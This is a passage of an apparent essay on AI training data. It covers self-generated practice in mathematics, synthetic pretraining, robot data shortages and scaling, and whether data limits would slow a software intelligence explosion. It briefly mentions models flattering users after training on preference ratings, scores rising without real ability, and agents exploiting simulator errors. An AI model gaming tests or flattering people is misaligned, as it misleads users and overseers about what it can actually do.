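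Disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture took a much longer argument. The conjecture concerns how many edges one may have to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. It held that this number grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Specialists disagreed about whether it was true, according to Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* In November 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved it in a 57-page paper, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the argument.

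Imitation alone can't explain results like these. Another internal OpenAI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026. Mathematicians had mostly believed since Erdős posed the problem that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. The model found better ones. If it had only repeated the prevailing view in its training text, it would have given the wrong answer.

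Much less is known about how the models acquired this ability. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch result took, what instructions the model received or how much researchers steered it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the company's system with the mathematical arguments in another set of results, and its staff with helping to write them up and translate them into Lean. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much of its models' mathematical skill comes from practice on checkable problems. Such practice is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference from how well mathematics suits it.

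The models are language models, which first trained on huge amounts of human writing, including mathematics. Human mathematicians had invented polynomials and polytopes, posed the conjectures and published decades of partial results. The 2026 results are strong evidence that a system can surpass its human examples when it can check its own work, but they aren't evidence that it could have done so without those examples.

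### Replacing text at the start of training

Two groups have tried to replace some of the human text at the start of training. The first group, Lee, Han and colleagues, trained models on coloured grids before any text (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026). The grids' meaningless patterns prepared a model for language better than ten times as much web text did.

Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten possible states. A small network with random parameters sets the rule for each cell's next state, based on the cell itself and its eight neighbours. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because these were too repetitive for a model to learn much from them. Every remaining sequence follows a different rule, and learning to infer such rules from earlier parts of a sequence is useful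 for language too. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones.

In the tests on educational web text, larger models gained more from the grid training. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 61 billion tokens of text after the grid training to match a model trained on 98 billion tokens of text alone. Training on 164 million tokens of grids therefore reduced the text it needed by about 37 billion tokens. It still needed the other 61 billion because the grids contain no words. The effect on reasoning tests was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

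The second group, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), used no natural data to train its models. Tel Aviv University publicised the study, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, in November 2026, and Xinhua summarised it in *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026). The researchers started with two small transformers with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. A computer runs the programs, which output strings of bytes, and the other transformer, the learner, tries to predict each next byte.

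The hard part was deciding which programs to reward. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output unpredictable by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead compared the direction in which the learner's parameters would need to change to better predict the new string with the direction in which they had changed since halfway through its training so far. A string the learner has already mastered requires almost no change, and random noise requires changes unrelated to its past progress, so both earn little reward. The generator earns the most for strings that build on what the learner has recently learned.

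The generator soon wrote programs that output recognisable mathematics, including the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Among 164 million random programs, the only mathematical patterns the researchers found were simple arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The learner trained on up to 34.36 billion bytes of output from the generator's programs and then had to predict real text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA.

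The learner's predictions improved steadily with compute in every case. On text, each tenfold increase in compute removed about a quarter of the loss that further training could still remove. The learner also showed some in-context learning. After seeing enough examples, it could reverse a string of characters almost perfectly, although it had never trained on that task.

To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

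L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u is the amount of universal structure a model has seen, such as repetition, nesting and counting, which occurs in almost any kind of data. D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that happen to be true of one particular world. A computer can generate universal structure without limit, but it could run programs forever without learning the capital of France. Self-play therefore leaves the D_c term unchanged, and the loss levels off well above that of a model trained on text. The researchers say that facts about a world have to come from contact with that world, and that they don't see their method as a replacement for natural data.

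They do think it could reduce the amount of natural data needed for training. In a follow-up test, a learner first trained through self-play needed 35 percent fewer audio tokens and 28 percent fewer image tokens to finish training than one that started from random parameters. But its advantage in loss had shrunk considerably by the end, and the comparison left out the compute used for self-play. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose their training settings, though not to train the models. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, at least 64,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4, and nobody has shown that the method works at a useful scale.

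### Where self-generated data works

Self-generated data improves a system when an external check separates good attempts from bad ones, such as the rules in chess, a proof checker in mathematics, or a set of tests in programming. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is relatively easy.

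A learned world model is a weaker substitute, because the agent trains on its errors too. Dreamer 4's model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in a player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent that practises inside it could learn to exploit errors that don't exist in the real game. Robot developers face the same problem with simulators. Much professional work has no automatic check, since no program can reliably tell whether a business plan is sound or a patient has received good advice.

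A model also cannot learn some facts through practice alone, such as who won an election last week, what is in a new law or how a newly discovered protein behaves. It has to get such information from people, instruments or experiments, because rewriting existing text adds no new facts.

A restriction on human data would therefore affect some abilities much more than others. A developer that already had a capable language model and lost access to all new writing could keep improving it at mathematics and programming by generating practice on its own computers, but the model's knowledge of the world would gradually go out of date. Continued progress in programming would be a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI, because it is the skill that developers most need to automate their own research.

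## Humanoid robots and self-driving cars

Self-generated practice works much less well for robots that handle real objects than for mathematics or programming. Robots also lack what language models started with, a huge stock of examples that people had already produced for other reasons. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images that a large model trains on. The largest comparable robot dataset held about one year of recordings.

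### From tokens to years

Goldberg takes the conversion from a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. He doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Someone who reads 300 words, or 400 tokens, a minute would take in about 210 million tokens a year by reading nonstop. In 100,000 years they would read 21 trillion tokens, which is between the sizes of the training sets for the K2-Horizon flagship (15 trillion) and DeepSeek-V4 (33 trillion).

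The figure depends on the assumptions and is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses the same reading speed but gets only 20,000 years, because the calculation covers a little over 2 trillion tokens and gives the reader time to rest. Goldberg counts text and images in the editorial but only text in an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

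Counting in years also treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot operation as equal amounts of data. The reader gets 24,000 tokens. The robot records video from several cameras and the position of every motor many times a second, but most of this is repetitive. Nobody has a good way to convert one into the other, and estimates of what a child learns through the eyes differ widely for the same reason.

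The comparison is based on the assumption that a robot needs at least as much data as a language model, and Goldberg expects it to need more because physical tasks are more complex. In principle, a robot needs less, because a person reaches adulthood after only about 100,000 waking hours, which add up to 11 years. A developer can also start with a model already trained on text and images, and add only the physical skills.

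### Where robot data comes from

The best data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while it records video and the exact position of every joint. This data is also the slowest to collect, because an hour of a trainer's work produces at most an hour of data.

Simulation is much cheaper and works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but Goldberg calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. When a gripper closes on something, the points of contact keep shifting, the material deforms slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

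This is the main reason humanoid robots learned to dance and sprint before they could clear a table. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human ever has, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). A dancing robot mostly has to predict its own body because, as the head of one robotics company told the newsletter, "the floor doesn't do anything". A robot that handles objects also has to predict how they will react, and a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all react differently to the same grip. Dancing may still take a lot of practice, but a computer can simulate most of it, so the robot needs little real-world data.

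Video of people is plentiful. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it doesn't record forces or motor commands, and he doubted that software could recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Later work suggests that imprecise movements can still be useful. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used 20,854 hours of video, nearly all of it from cameras that people wore while they worked. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The estimates were noisy, but a robot first trained on them did far better at tasks such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps than one that wasn't. Wearable cameras show the hands much better than most YouTube videos do, so this only partly answers Goldberg's objection.

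Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already doing paid work. General-purpose robots don't exist yet, so he proposes to start with robots that do narrow jobs. Conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry, physics and motion planning, would make them reliable enough to sell. They would then record data as they worked, and their owners could use it to teach them related skills. His examples are Waymo's robotaxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years, far more than the largest teleoperated dataset he cites, but all of it came from handling packages.

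### The case for relying on data

The journal published a debate alongside the editorial. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether models trained on large sets of demonstrations will come to control robots without explicit models of physics. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the live version, held at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025.

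Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that physical models work in controlled settings but their assumptions fail elsewhere, and that nobody can write down equations for folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, a behavior programmers previously had to code by hand.

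Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL countered that real-world data is scarce and that physical tasks vary without limit. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems "that work, until they suddenly don't". This is a serious objection where a failure could injure someone.

The two camps disagree less than the title of the debate suggests. Tedrake expects robots to need both data and models, and Goldberg accepts that systems trained purely on data will eventually win. They disagree mostly about how soon enough data will exist, and the supply has grown quickly since the debate.

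### How fast the gap is closing

The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports that Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, which fits Goldberg's estimate that the largest dataset contained one year of data. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a dataset of 270,000 hours, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist AI trained its next model, GEN-1, on half a million hours.

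Video datasets of people at work have grown even faster. *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of manual labour filmed from the worker's point of view. Build AI, which made it, released a dataset of roughly a million hours in April 2026, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026).

| Dataset | Content | Hours | Years, if played non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
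| Physical Intelligence's first model | Robot recordings | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| EgoScale | Mostly first-person video | 20,854 | 2.4 |
| Egocentric-100K | First-person video | 100,405 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Package-handling robots | 193,000 | 22 |
| GEN-1 | Handling of real objects | 500,000 | 57 |
| Egocentric-1M | First-person video | about 1 million | 114 |

Even the largest of these would have to be almost 900 times larger to reach 100,000 years. Generalist would need about 1,700 years to reach that total at 10,000 hours a week, or about 11 years if its total doubled every year.

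But the GEN-1 dataset is already five times as long as the time a person spends awake before adulthood, and no robot has an adult's dexterity. A person also feels what they touch and chooses what to try next, and watching video can't replace either. Still, the comparison suggests that inefficient learning holds robots back at least as much as a lack of data.

The datasets also differ in how much they help. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates each kind of data on how closely it resembles the robot's own experience, how varied it is and how cheaply people can collect more of it. Teleoperation data is closest to the robot's experience but the hardest to expand, and first-person video is the reverse.

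It would be hard to slow robotics by withholding video. Build AI released a million hours of video under a licence that allows free commercial use, and a company can record more by paying people to wear cameras.

### Learning from a few demonstrations

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 everyday tasks such as opening a door, using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. An eight-year-old would find most of them trivial. Three and a half months later, a Physical Intelligence robot had done 10 of them. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that it further trained an existing model, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks. Learning to turn a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI. Across the tasks, the robot succeeded in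 52 percent of attempts on average, and it took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every one.

The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks. This model had learned from text and images but not from robots, and it never completed a task. On average it got 9 percent of the way through, compared with 72 percent for the robot model. The few hours of demonstrations were enough only because the robot model had already trained on many other physical tasks.

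In August 2026, two companies reported that their robots could learn a new task from a single demonstration. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that attempts a task after receiving a recording of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the rate rose to 83 percent. The company calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest.

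Skild AI tested its model, S1, on longer tasks that were not in its training data, such as potting a plant and cooking a pancake, some of which took ten minutes. After watching one video, the robot got 66 percent of the steps right. When it failed a step, a person stepped in so that the company could score the rest. If failures were independent, a robot with that success rate would finish a ten-step task unaided about 2 percent of the time, while one that got 99 percent of steps right would finish 90 percent of the time.

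Skild's robot learned about as much from a single video as from 380 ordinary training examples, but training on 2,000 examples still did better, at 86 percent. Learning from a video in this way is the robotic version of in-context learning. It needs little data for each new task but depends on earlier training on a very large dataset. The version of S1 in this comparison had trained on 100,000 hours of data.

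Holson published a harder list of tasks in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them.

### Scaling laws for robots

Robots improve predictably with more data, much as language models do. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video and measured the error in their predictions of hand and wrist movements. They fitted:

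L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the error and D is the number of hours of video. The formula can't be right as published, because the error would be negative for anything over about 3,000 hours. It gives sensible values if D is in thousands of hours, with an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. On that reading, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The error would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

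The improvement carried over to a real robot. On a scale that gives partial credit, its average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) also found that success rose with every addition of human video, up to 7,831 hours, with the same amount of robot data.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) shows how much data later gains could require. Success on a standard set of robot tasks was 71.2 percent with 100 hours of first-person video and 80.0 percent with 10,000, so each tenfold increase in data added about 4.4 percentage points. If that continued, a robot would need around 200 million hours of video, or 24,000 years, to reach 99 percent. This extrapolates much too far beyond the results to be a forecast, and the gains were larger in unfamiliar conditions. Developers can also reach high reliability with less data by collecting it for the particular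 task. Generalist AI reached up to 99 percent on some tasks by adding more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

*Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews earlier scaling laws for robots and finds that adding new objects and surroundings often helps more than adding examples in the same conditions. Generalist's own comparisons of training sets suggest the same.

Precision may be the most expensive thing to learn from data. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms to push a square peg into a hole and varied the gap between them. They found that the number of demonstrations needed, N, follows:

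log(N) = m/(P − c) + n

P is the gap in millimetres, c is the smallest gap the system could ever master, and m and n are fitted constants. For this task c was 2.35 millimetres. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but the constants match the team's other results if it is 2. With base 2, a robot that has to succeed 90 percent of the time would need about 2,300 demonstrations for a gap of 10 millimetres, 12,000 for 7 millimetres, 300,000 for 5 millimetres and almost 30 million for 4 millimetres. The team trained on at most a few thousand demonstrations, so the larger numbers are extrapolations.

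The limit depends on the whole system, though. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c to 3.85 millimetres. Replacing cautious demonstrations, full of small corrections, with direct ones lowered c to 1.27 millimetres. Near the limit, a better sensor or clearer demonstrations can improve precision more than any realistic amount of extra data could. Conventional controllers can also achieve high precision with no training data, which supports Goldberg's case for keeping them.

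### Self-driving cars

Cars are the robots with the most real-world experience. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously and that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its system. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Thirty hours at 30 miles an hour is 900 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 220,000 times as far as a learner, and Tesla's about 11 million times as far.

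These ratios exaggerate how much more data a self-driving car needs than a teenager to learn to drive. The companies probably train on only part of the mileage, and much of its value lies in rare events that a learner may never encounter. Waymo's cars also crash less often than human drivers in the areas where they operate, which is a higher standard than passing a driving test. And the teenager has already spent more than 15 years learning how objects and people move.

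The post attributes another large part of the gap to the size of the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each if it held nothing else. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is more than 4,000 times larger. A network small enough to fit in the car may need an enormous number of miles to make up for its size. The post argues that missing world models are unlikely to explain the gap, because both companies already train their systems in simulated worlds generated by neural networks.

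The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much model size could matter. With its refitted constants, it predicts that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 33 trillion tokens would do no better than a brain-sized model trained on about 0.35 trillion. This 95-fold reduction in data is much larger than the sevenfold limit for compute-optimal models because the small model is so heavily overtrained. The formula describes text and may not apply to driving, but Generalist saw something similar in robots, where 1-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from more data while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Onboard model size could therefore plausibly account for a factor of a hundred or so, which still leaves a factor of thousands to explain.

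A company could also get around the size limit, which applies only to the network that runs in the car. If a very large model could learn to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, the company could train it in a data centre and then use it to teach a small one. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive from so little practice, even after the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books. He says that if one existed, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

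The post's author replied that there is a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is about 17,500 hours, almost 600 times what a learner gets. The author also accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing. Even on this optimistic guess, small computers are only part of the explanation.

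### Obstacles other than data

More data would not stop a robot from overheating. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it has to stop for about 10 minutes, according to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. Most humanoids with legs also have to balance actively, so they fall over if the motors stop, and a falling robot can hurt someone. Agility Robotics keeps its robots in enclosures away from workers. 1X, which plans to put humanoids in homes, will exclude families with young children from its testing programme. Wheels solve much of the balance problem, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

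Some faults appear only after long use. In a few of Agility's robots, a circuit board in the leg gradually bent over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable and the robot fell. No number of demonstrations would have taught Physical Intelligence's robot to turn a shirt sleeve the right way out, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside.

Reliability depends partly on data and partly on engineering and time. The Robot Report notes that for some tasks, a robot must succeed more than 99 percent of the time to be useful. Self-driving cars show how long the last few percent can take. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade after that announcement, Waymo operates in 11 cities, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

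### Whether general AI needs a body

AGI doesn't need a robot body if it is defined by cognitive work. The language models that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026 had none. A shortage of robot data could therefore hold back humanoid robots for many years without delaying AGI in this sense. The shortage would be an obstacle if AGI also had to do physical work such as plumbing and nursing.

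One argument for giving an AI a body is that it can't understand the physical world without acting in it. Physical Intelligence points out that people don't write instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company's vision-language model failed every task, which is good evidence that text and images don't teach motor skill. But a person can plan a kitchen or diagnose an engine fault without doing the manual work, and a model can learn from text much of what these tasks require.

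Progress in robotics may depend on general AI. Current robot models struggle with jobs that last more than a few minutes, and Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. An AI that was very good at programming and physics could also build better simulators, which would reduce the need for real-world recordings. Until capable robots exist, a general AI could get physical work done by giving instructions to people.

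## Data on real work and AI that improves itself

An AI that could do AI research might remove its own need for vast amounts of data. People learn from much less data than current AI does, so more efficient learners are possible, and thousands of automated researchers might discover how to build one much sooner than humans would. Each generation of AI could then build a better successor in less time, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, all the progress comes from better algorithms and training data, with no extra chips.

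Such a loop could produce an AI that is superb at AI research but mediocre at most other work. Whether it would become generally capable depends largely on how it could learn the other jobs people do.

### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly lead to an AI that is better than people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would have only tests to aim at, so its scores might rise without much change in what it could do elsewhere.

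Reed first observes that models become good at what they practise. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a frontier model. If practice at one task made models good at many others, developers would have little reason to fix failures one at a time.

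AI companies lack the data to train AI on most tasks. Programming is an exception because the code that people have put online is the work itself. For most other jobs, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps someone took. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to give AI its current coding ability, and he thinks most other jobs lack a comparable source of data.

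Reed then argues that better sample efficiency can't solve the problem, because even the most efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He also doesn't think companies can simulate the missing data. An AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is accurate, and even in programming, automatic grading is unreliable. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he adds that some information exists only once people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

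Reed is probably right that some real-world experience is unavoidable, but his point about sample efficiency is weaker than he suggests. People starting a new job have no data from doing it either, and they learn by watching others and making mistakes. An AI also gets data once it starts working, and its sample efficiency determines whether it needs weeks or centuries of experience. Reed answers that researchers in a data centre couldn't develop such an efficient learner because they would have no realistic problems to test it on.

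### Whether a better learning method would transfer

Forethought thinks learning algorithms developed for one domain could work in others. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can also train a network to play Go. Developers designed transformers for text and later used them for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life as hunter-gatherers, and people now use it to learn string theory.

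Forethought suggests that automated researchers could find a method that transfers by developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. If an AI using a method that worked for mathematics and code also learned to play World of Warcraft and use obscure accounting software, the method would probably work in an office too. Companies could also test it on a few real jobs, so the research would not have to be as isolated as Reed imagines.

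The historical examples are good evidence that learning methods can transfer, but they are all successes, and people adapted many of the methods for each new use. Digital tasks also tend to give quick, clear feedback. A method that learns well from a failed software test might learn much less from a business decision whose results are ambiguous and take years to appear.

Forethought agrees with Reed that AI will need data from real work, but expects companies to collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. An AI that learns as efficiently as a person would need perhaps ten years' worth. An AI that needed 1,000 times as much, or 10,000 years, would require four months of recordings from 30,000 people in each job. Forethought expects AI to learn about as efficiently as people do, and guesses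 that in competitive industries it would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

Recording more people doesn't speed up every kind of feedback, however. Four months of recordings from 1,000 executives would include many meetings but wouldn't show how the decisions made in them turned out five years later.

### Shortages before and during an explosion

The loop can't start until AI matches human AI researchers, and Forethought thinks a lack of data might delay this significantly. Code is abundant, but there are few records of what Forethought calls research taste, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to create practice material for most parts of a researcher's job. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed also expects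 the need for such data to slow an intelligence explosion. But AI companies are better placed to collect this data than data on any other profession, because they employ the researchers, can record their work, and can run experiments to find out whether an idea was good.

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem once an intelligence explosion begins. Software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment. Forethought does expect two other shortages to slow progress.

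AI progress may slow at what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers now improve their data by filtering web pages, paying experts for demonstrations, or having models rebuild software that people wrote. All of these methods rely on existing human skill. An AI that had surpassed the best people would have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. It could also invent problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects this to work but to cost more than copying experts. It adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so the effect may be small if progress in those fields hasn't slowed.

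Forethought calls the other shortage a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about transformers from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs, as well as the paper that introduced them. If an AI invented a replacement, none of that material would exist. The AI might then fall behind human researchers in using its own invention, even if it matched them on the old methods. It could write its own tutorials and examples, but this would take compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. The problem should fade as models learn more efficiently, since a good human researcher can master a new method from a few papers.

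### How a handicap affects acceleration

Forethought suggests that such shortages might make every step of an intelligence explosion take 50 percent longer, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the total time. The small-scale experiment by Patel and Han allows a rough check. In it, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The same total progress would have taken about 50 percent longer if data had improved half as fast, and almost three times as long if data had not improved at all.

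A constant handicap slows an explosion without stopping its acceleration. Suppose the first step would normally take 12 months and each later step half as long as the one before. Multiplying every step by 1.5 makes them 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, and each is still half as long as the last. The result is different if the handicap grows:

| Step | No handicap | Constant: always 1.5 times as long | Growing by half at each step | Doubling at each step |
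|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 | 18 |
| Total | 22.5 | 33.75 | 49.2 | 72 |

In the last two columns, the handicap starts at 1.5 and then grows. If it grows by 50 percent at each step, the acceleration weakens, and if it doubles, the acceleration stops. A weaker explosion would be easier to stop. If each step normally took 80 percent as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by 25 percent a step would cancel the acceleration.

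Forethought assumes that the handicap stays roughly constant because every new method arrives without human writing about it. The handicap could grow at first, since early inventions would probably resemble transformers, which humans have written about, while later ones would build on other AI inventions. It would stop growing once no human writing was relevant.

Getting examples of better-than-human work could be a more lasting problem. In mathematics, a proof checker works just as well on a proof that no person could have found. But the only reliable way to check a decision about which line of research to pursue might be a large experiment, and an AI with a fixed number of chips can't run many of those. If research gets harder to judge as it gets more advanced, this problem will grow.

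The forecasts that the handicap is meant to correct also have a problem. Forecasters often use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. A constant handicap doesn't change r, but Forethought accepts that a halt in the growth of training compute might halve it, because some algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs. Forethought says this drop in r could plausibly block an explosion, and treats it as a result of a compute shortage.

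The same reasoning could apply to data, because developers have also been buying more and more of it from people. Suppose past progress gave an r of 1.5, but a third of the gains depended on growing purchases of human-made data. If those purchases stopped growing, r would be 1 and progress would not accelerate. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects developers to spend tens of billions of dollars on custom environments before they automate AI research, and cites this as a main reason to doubt a software-only explosion.

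Automated researchers might make up for the lost purchases by producing more data, which would keep r from falling. Nobody has measured how much past progress depended on growing purchases. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in software gains. It also estimates that limits on compute alone could cut the returns to research about threefold, which would put r below 1. Forethought's claim that data won't prevent an explosion is therefore plausible, but it relies on the untested assumption that the handicap stays constant.

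### The market for practice data

Developers already pay experts to produce much of the data that Reed says is missing. These experts write tasks, example solutions and rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers that no program can check. Contrary Research reports that Mercor offers developers access to more than 30,000 experts in fields such as medicine, law and investment banking. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

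This work has largely replaced simpler ratings of which chatbot answer people prefer. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, explains that such ratings are a crude signal because a model can learn to flatter users instead of checking its facts.

Companies also sell practice environments such as simulated workplaces. Anthropic reportedly considered spending more than $1 billion on them, according to the news aggregator AllMind AI. That would pay for 100,000 environments of the kind Mechanize describes if a week of an engineer's time cost $10,000. Fixing failures one at a time may therefore be affordable, though inelegant. The two parts of the market are merging. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* reports that Mercor is buying Deeptune, which specialises in environments.

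Most spending figures come from press reports, and they cover different years:

| Company | What it sells | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Expert data | More than $1 billion in revenue, 2024 |
| Scale AI | Expert data | $870 million in revenue, 2024 |
| Mercor | Experts and environments | Revenue of $450 million a year, October 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | Finished expert datasets | Valued at over $3.5 billion, October 2026 |

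The market has kept growing. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Snorkel AI's revenue recently rose about 18-fold. The company used to sell data-labelling tools and now sells finished datasets. Its experts write rules and label a small set of real examples, and programs then use the rules to label or generate far more. For a cancer centre, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and checked them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model identified a type of cancer with 93 percent accuracy. A few experts can evidently produce much more data this way than they could write themselves.

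Developers also generate data with their own models, which takes around 20 percent of their compute, according to guesses cited by Transformer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a fifth of that would be about $2 billion. The true figure could be much lower, because the total probably includes the cost of serving customers. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and a developer of Anthropic's size could still afford to buy far more data than the table's figures suggest, because the combined yearly revenue of Surge, Scale and Mercor is only about $2.3 billion.

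Records from deployed systems come closest to the practice Reed has in mind, but they are much harder to buy. A coding assistant can record what it tried, whether the program worked and what the user changed. AI companies use their own coding tools, so they can collect these records without anyone else's permission. In most other industries the records belong to customers, and AI companies normally promise business customers never to train on their data. A firm whose expertise sets it apart has good reason to insist on this, since a model trained on its records could help its competitors.

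Forethought expects deals to overcome this reluctance. An AI company could offer a firm more than it expects to earn on its own, or train a private version that works only for that firm. Once one firm in an industry had automated its work, its rivals would struggle to hold out. But private versions would learn more slowly than a model trained on pooled records. Forethought also acknowledges that mistrust, employees' resistance and the law could delay deals. Reed thinks that companies with such records have much more power than they realise. He adds that AI developers could avoid negotiating by going into business themselves, for example by opening a factory and paying its workers to wear cameras.

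### Work that is hard to grade

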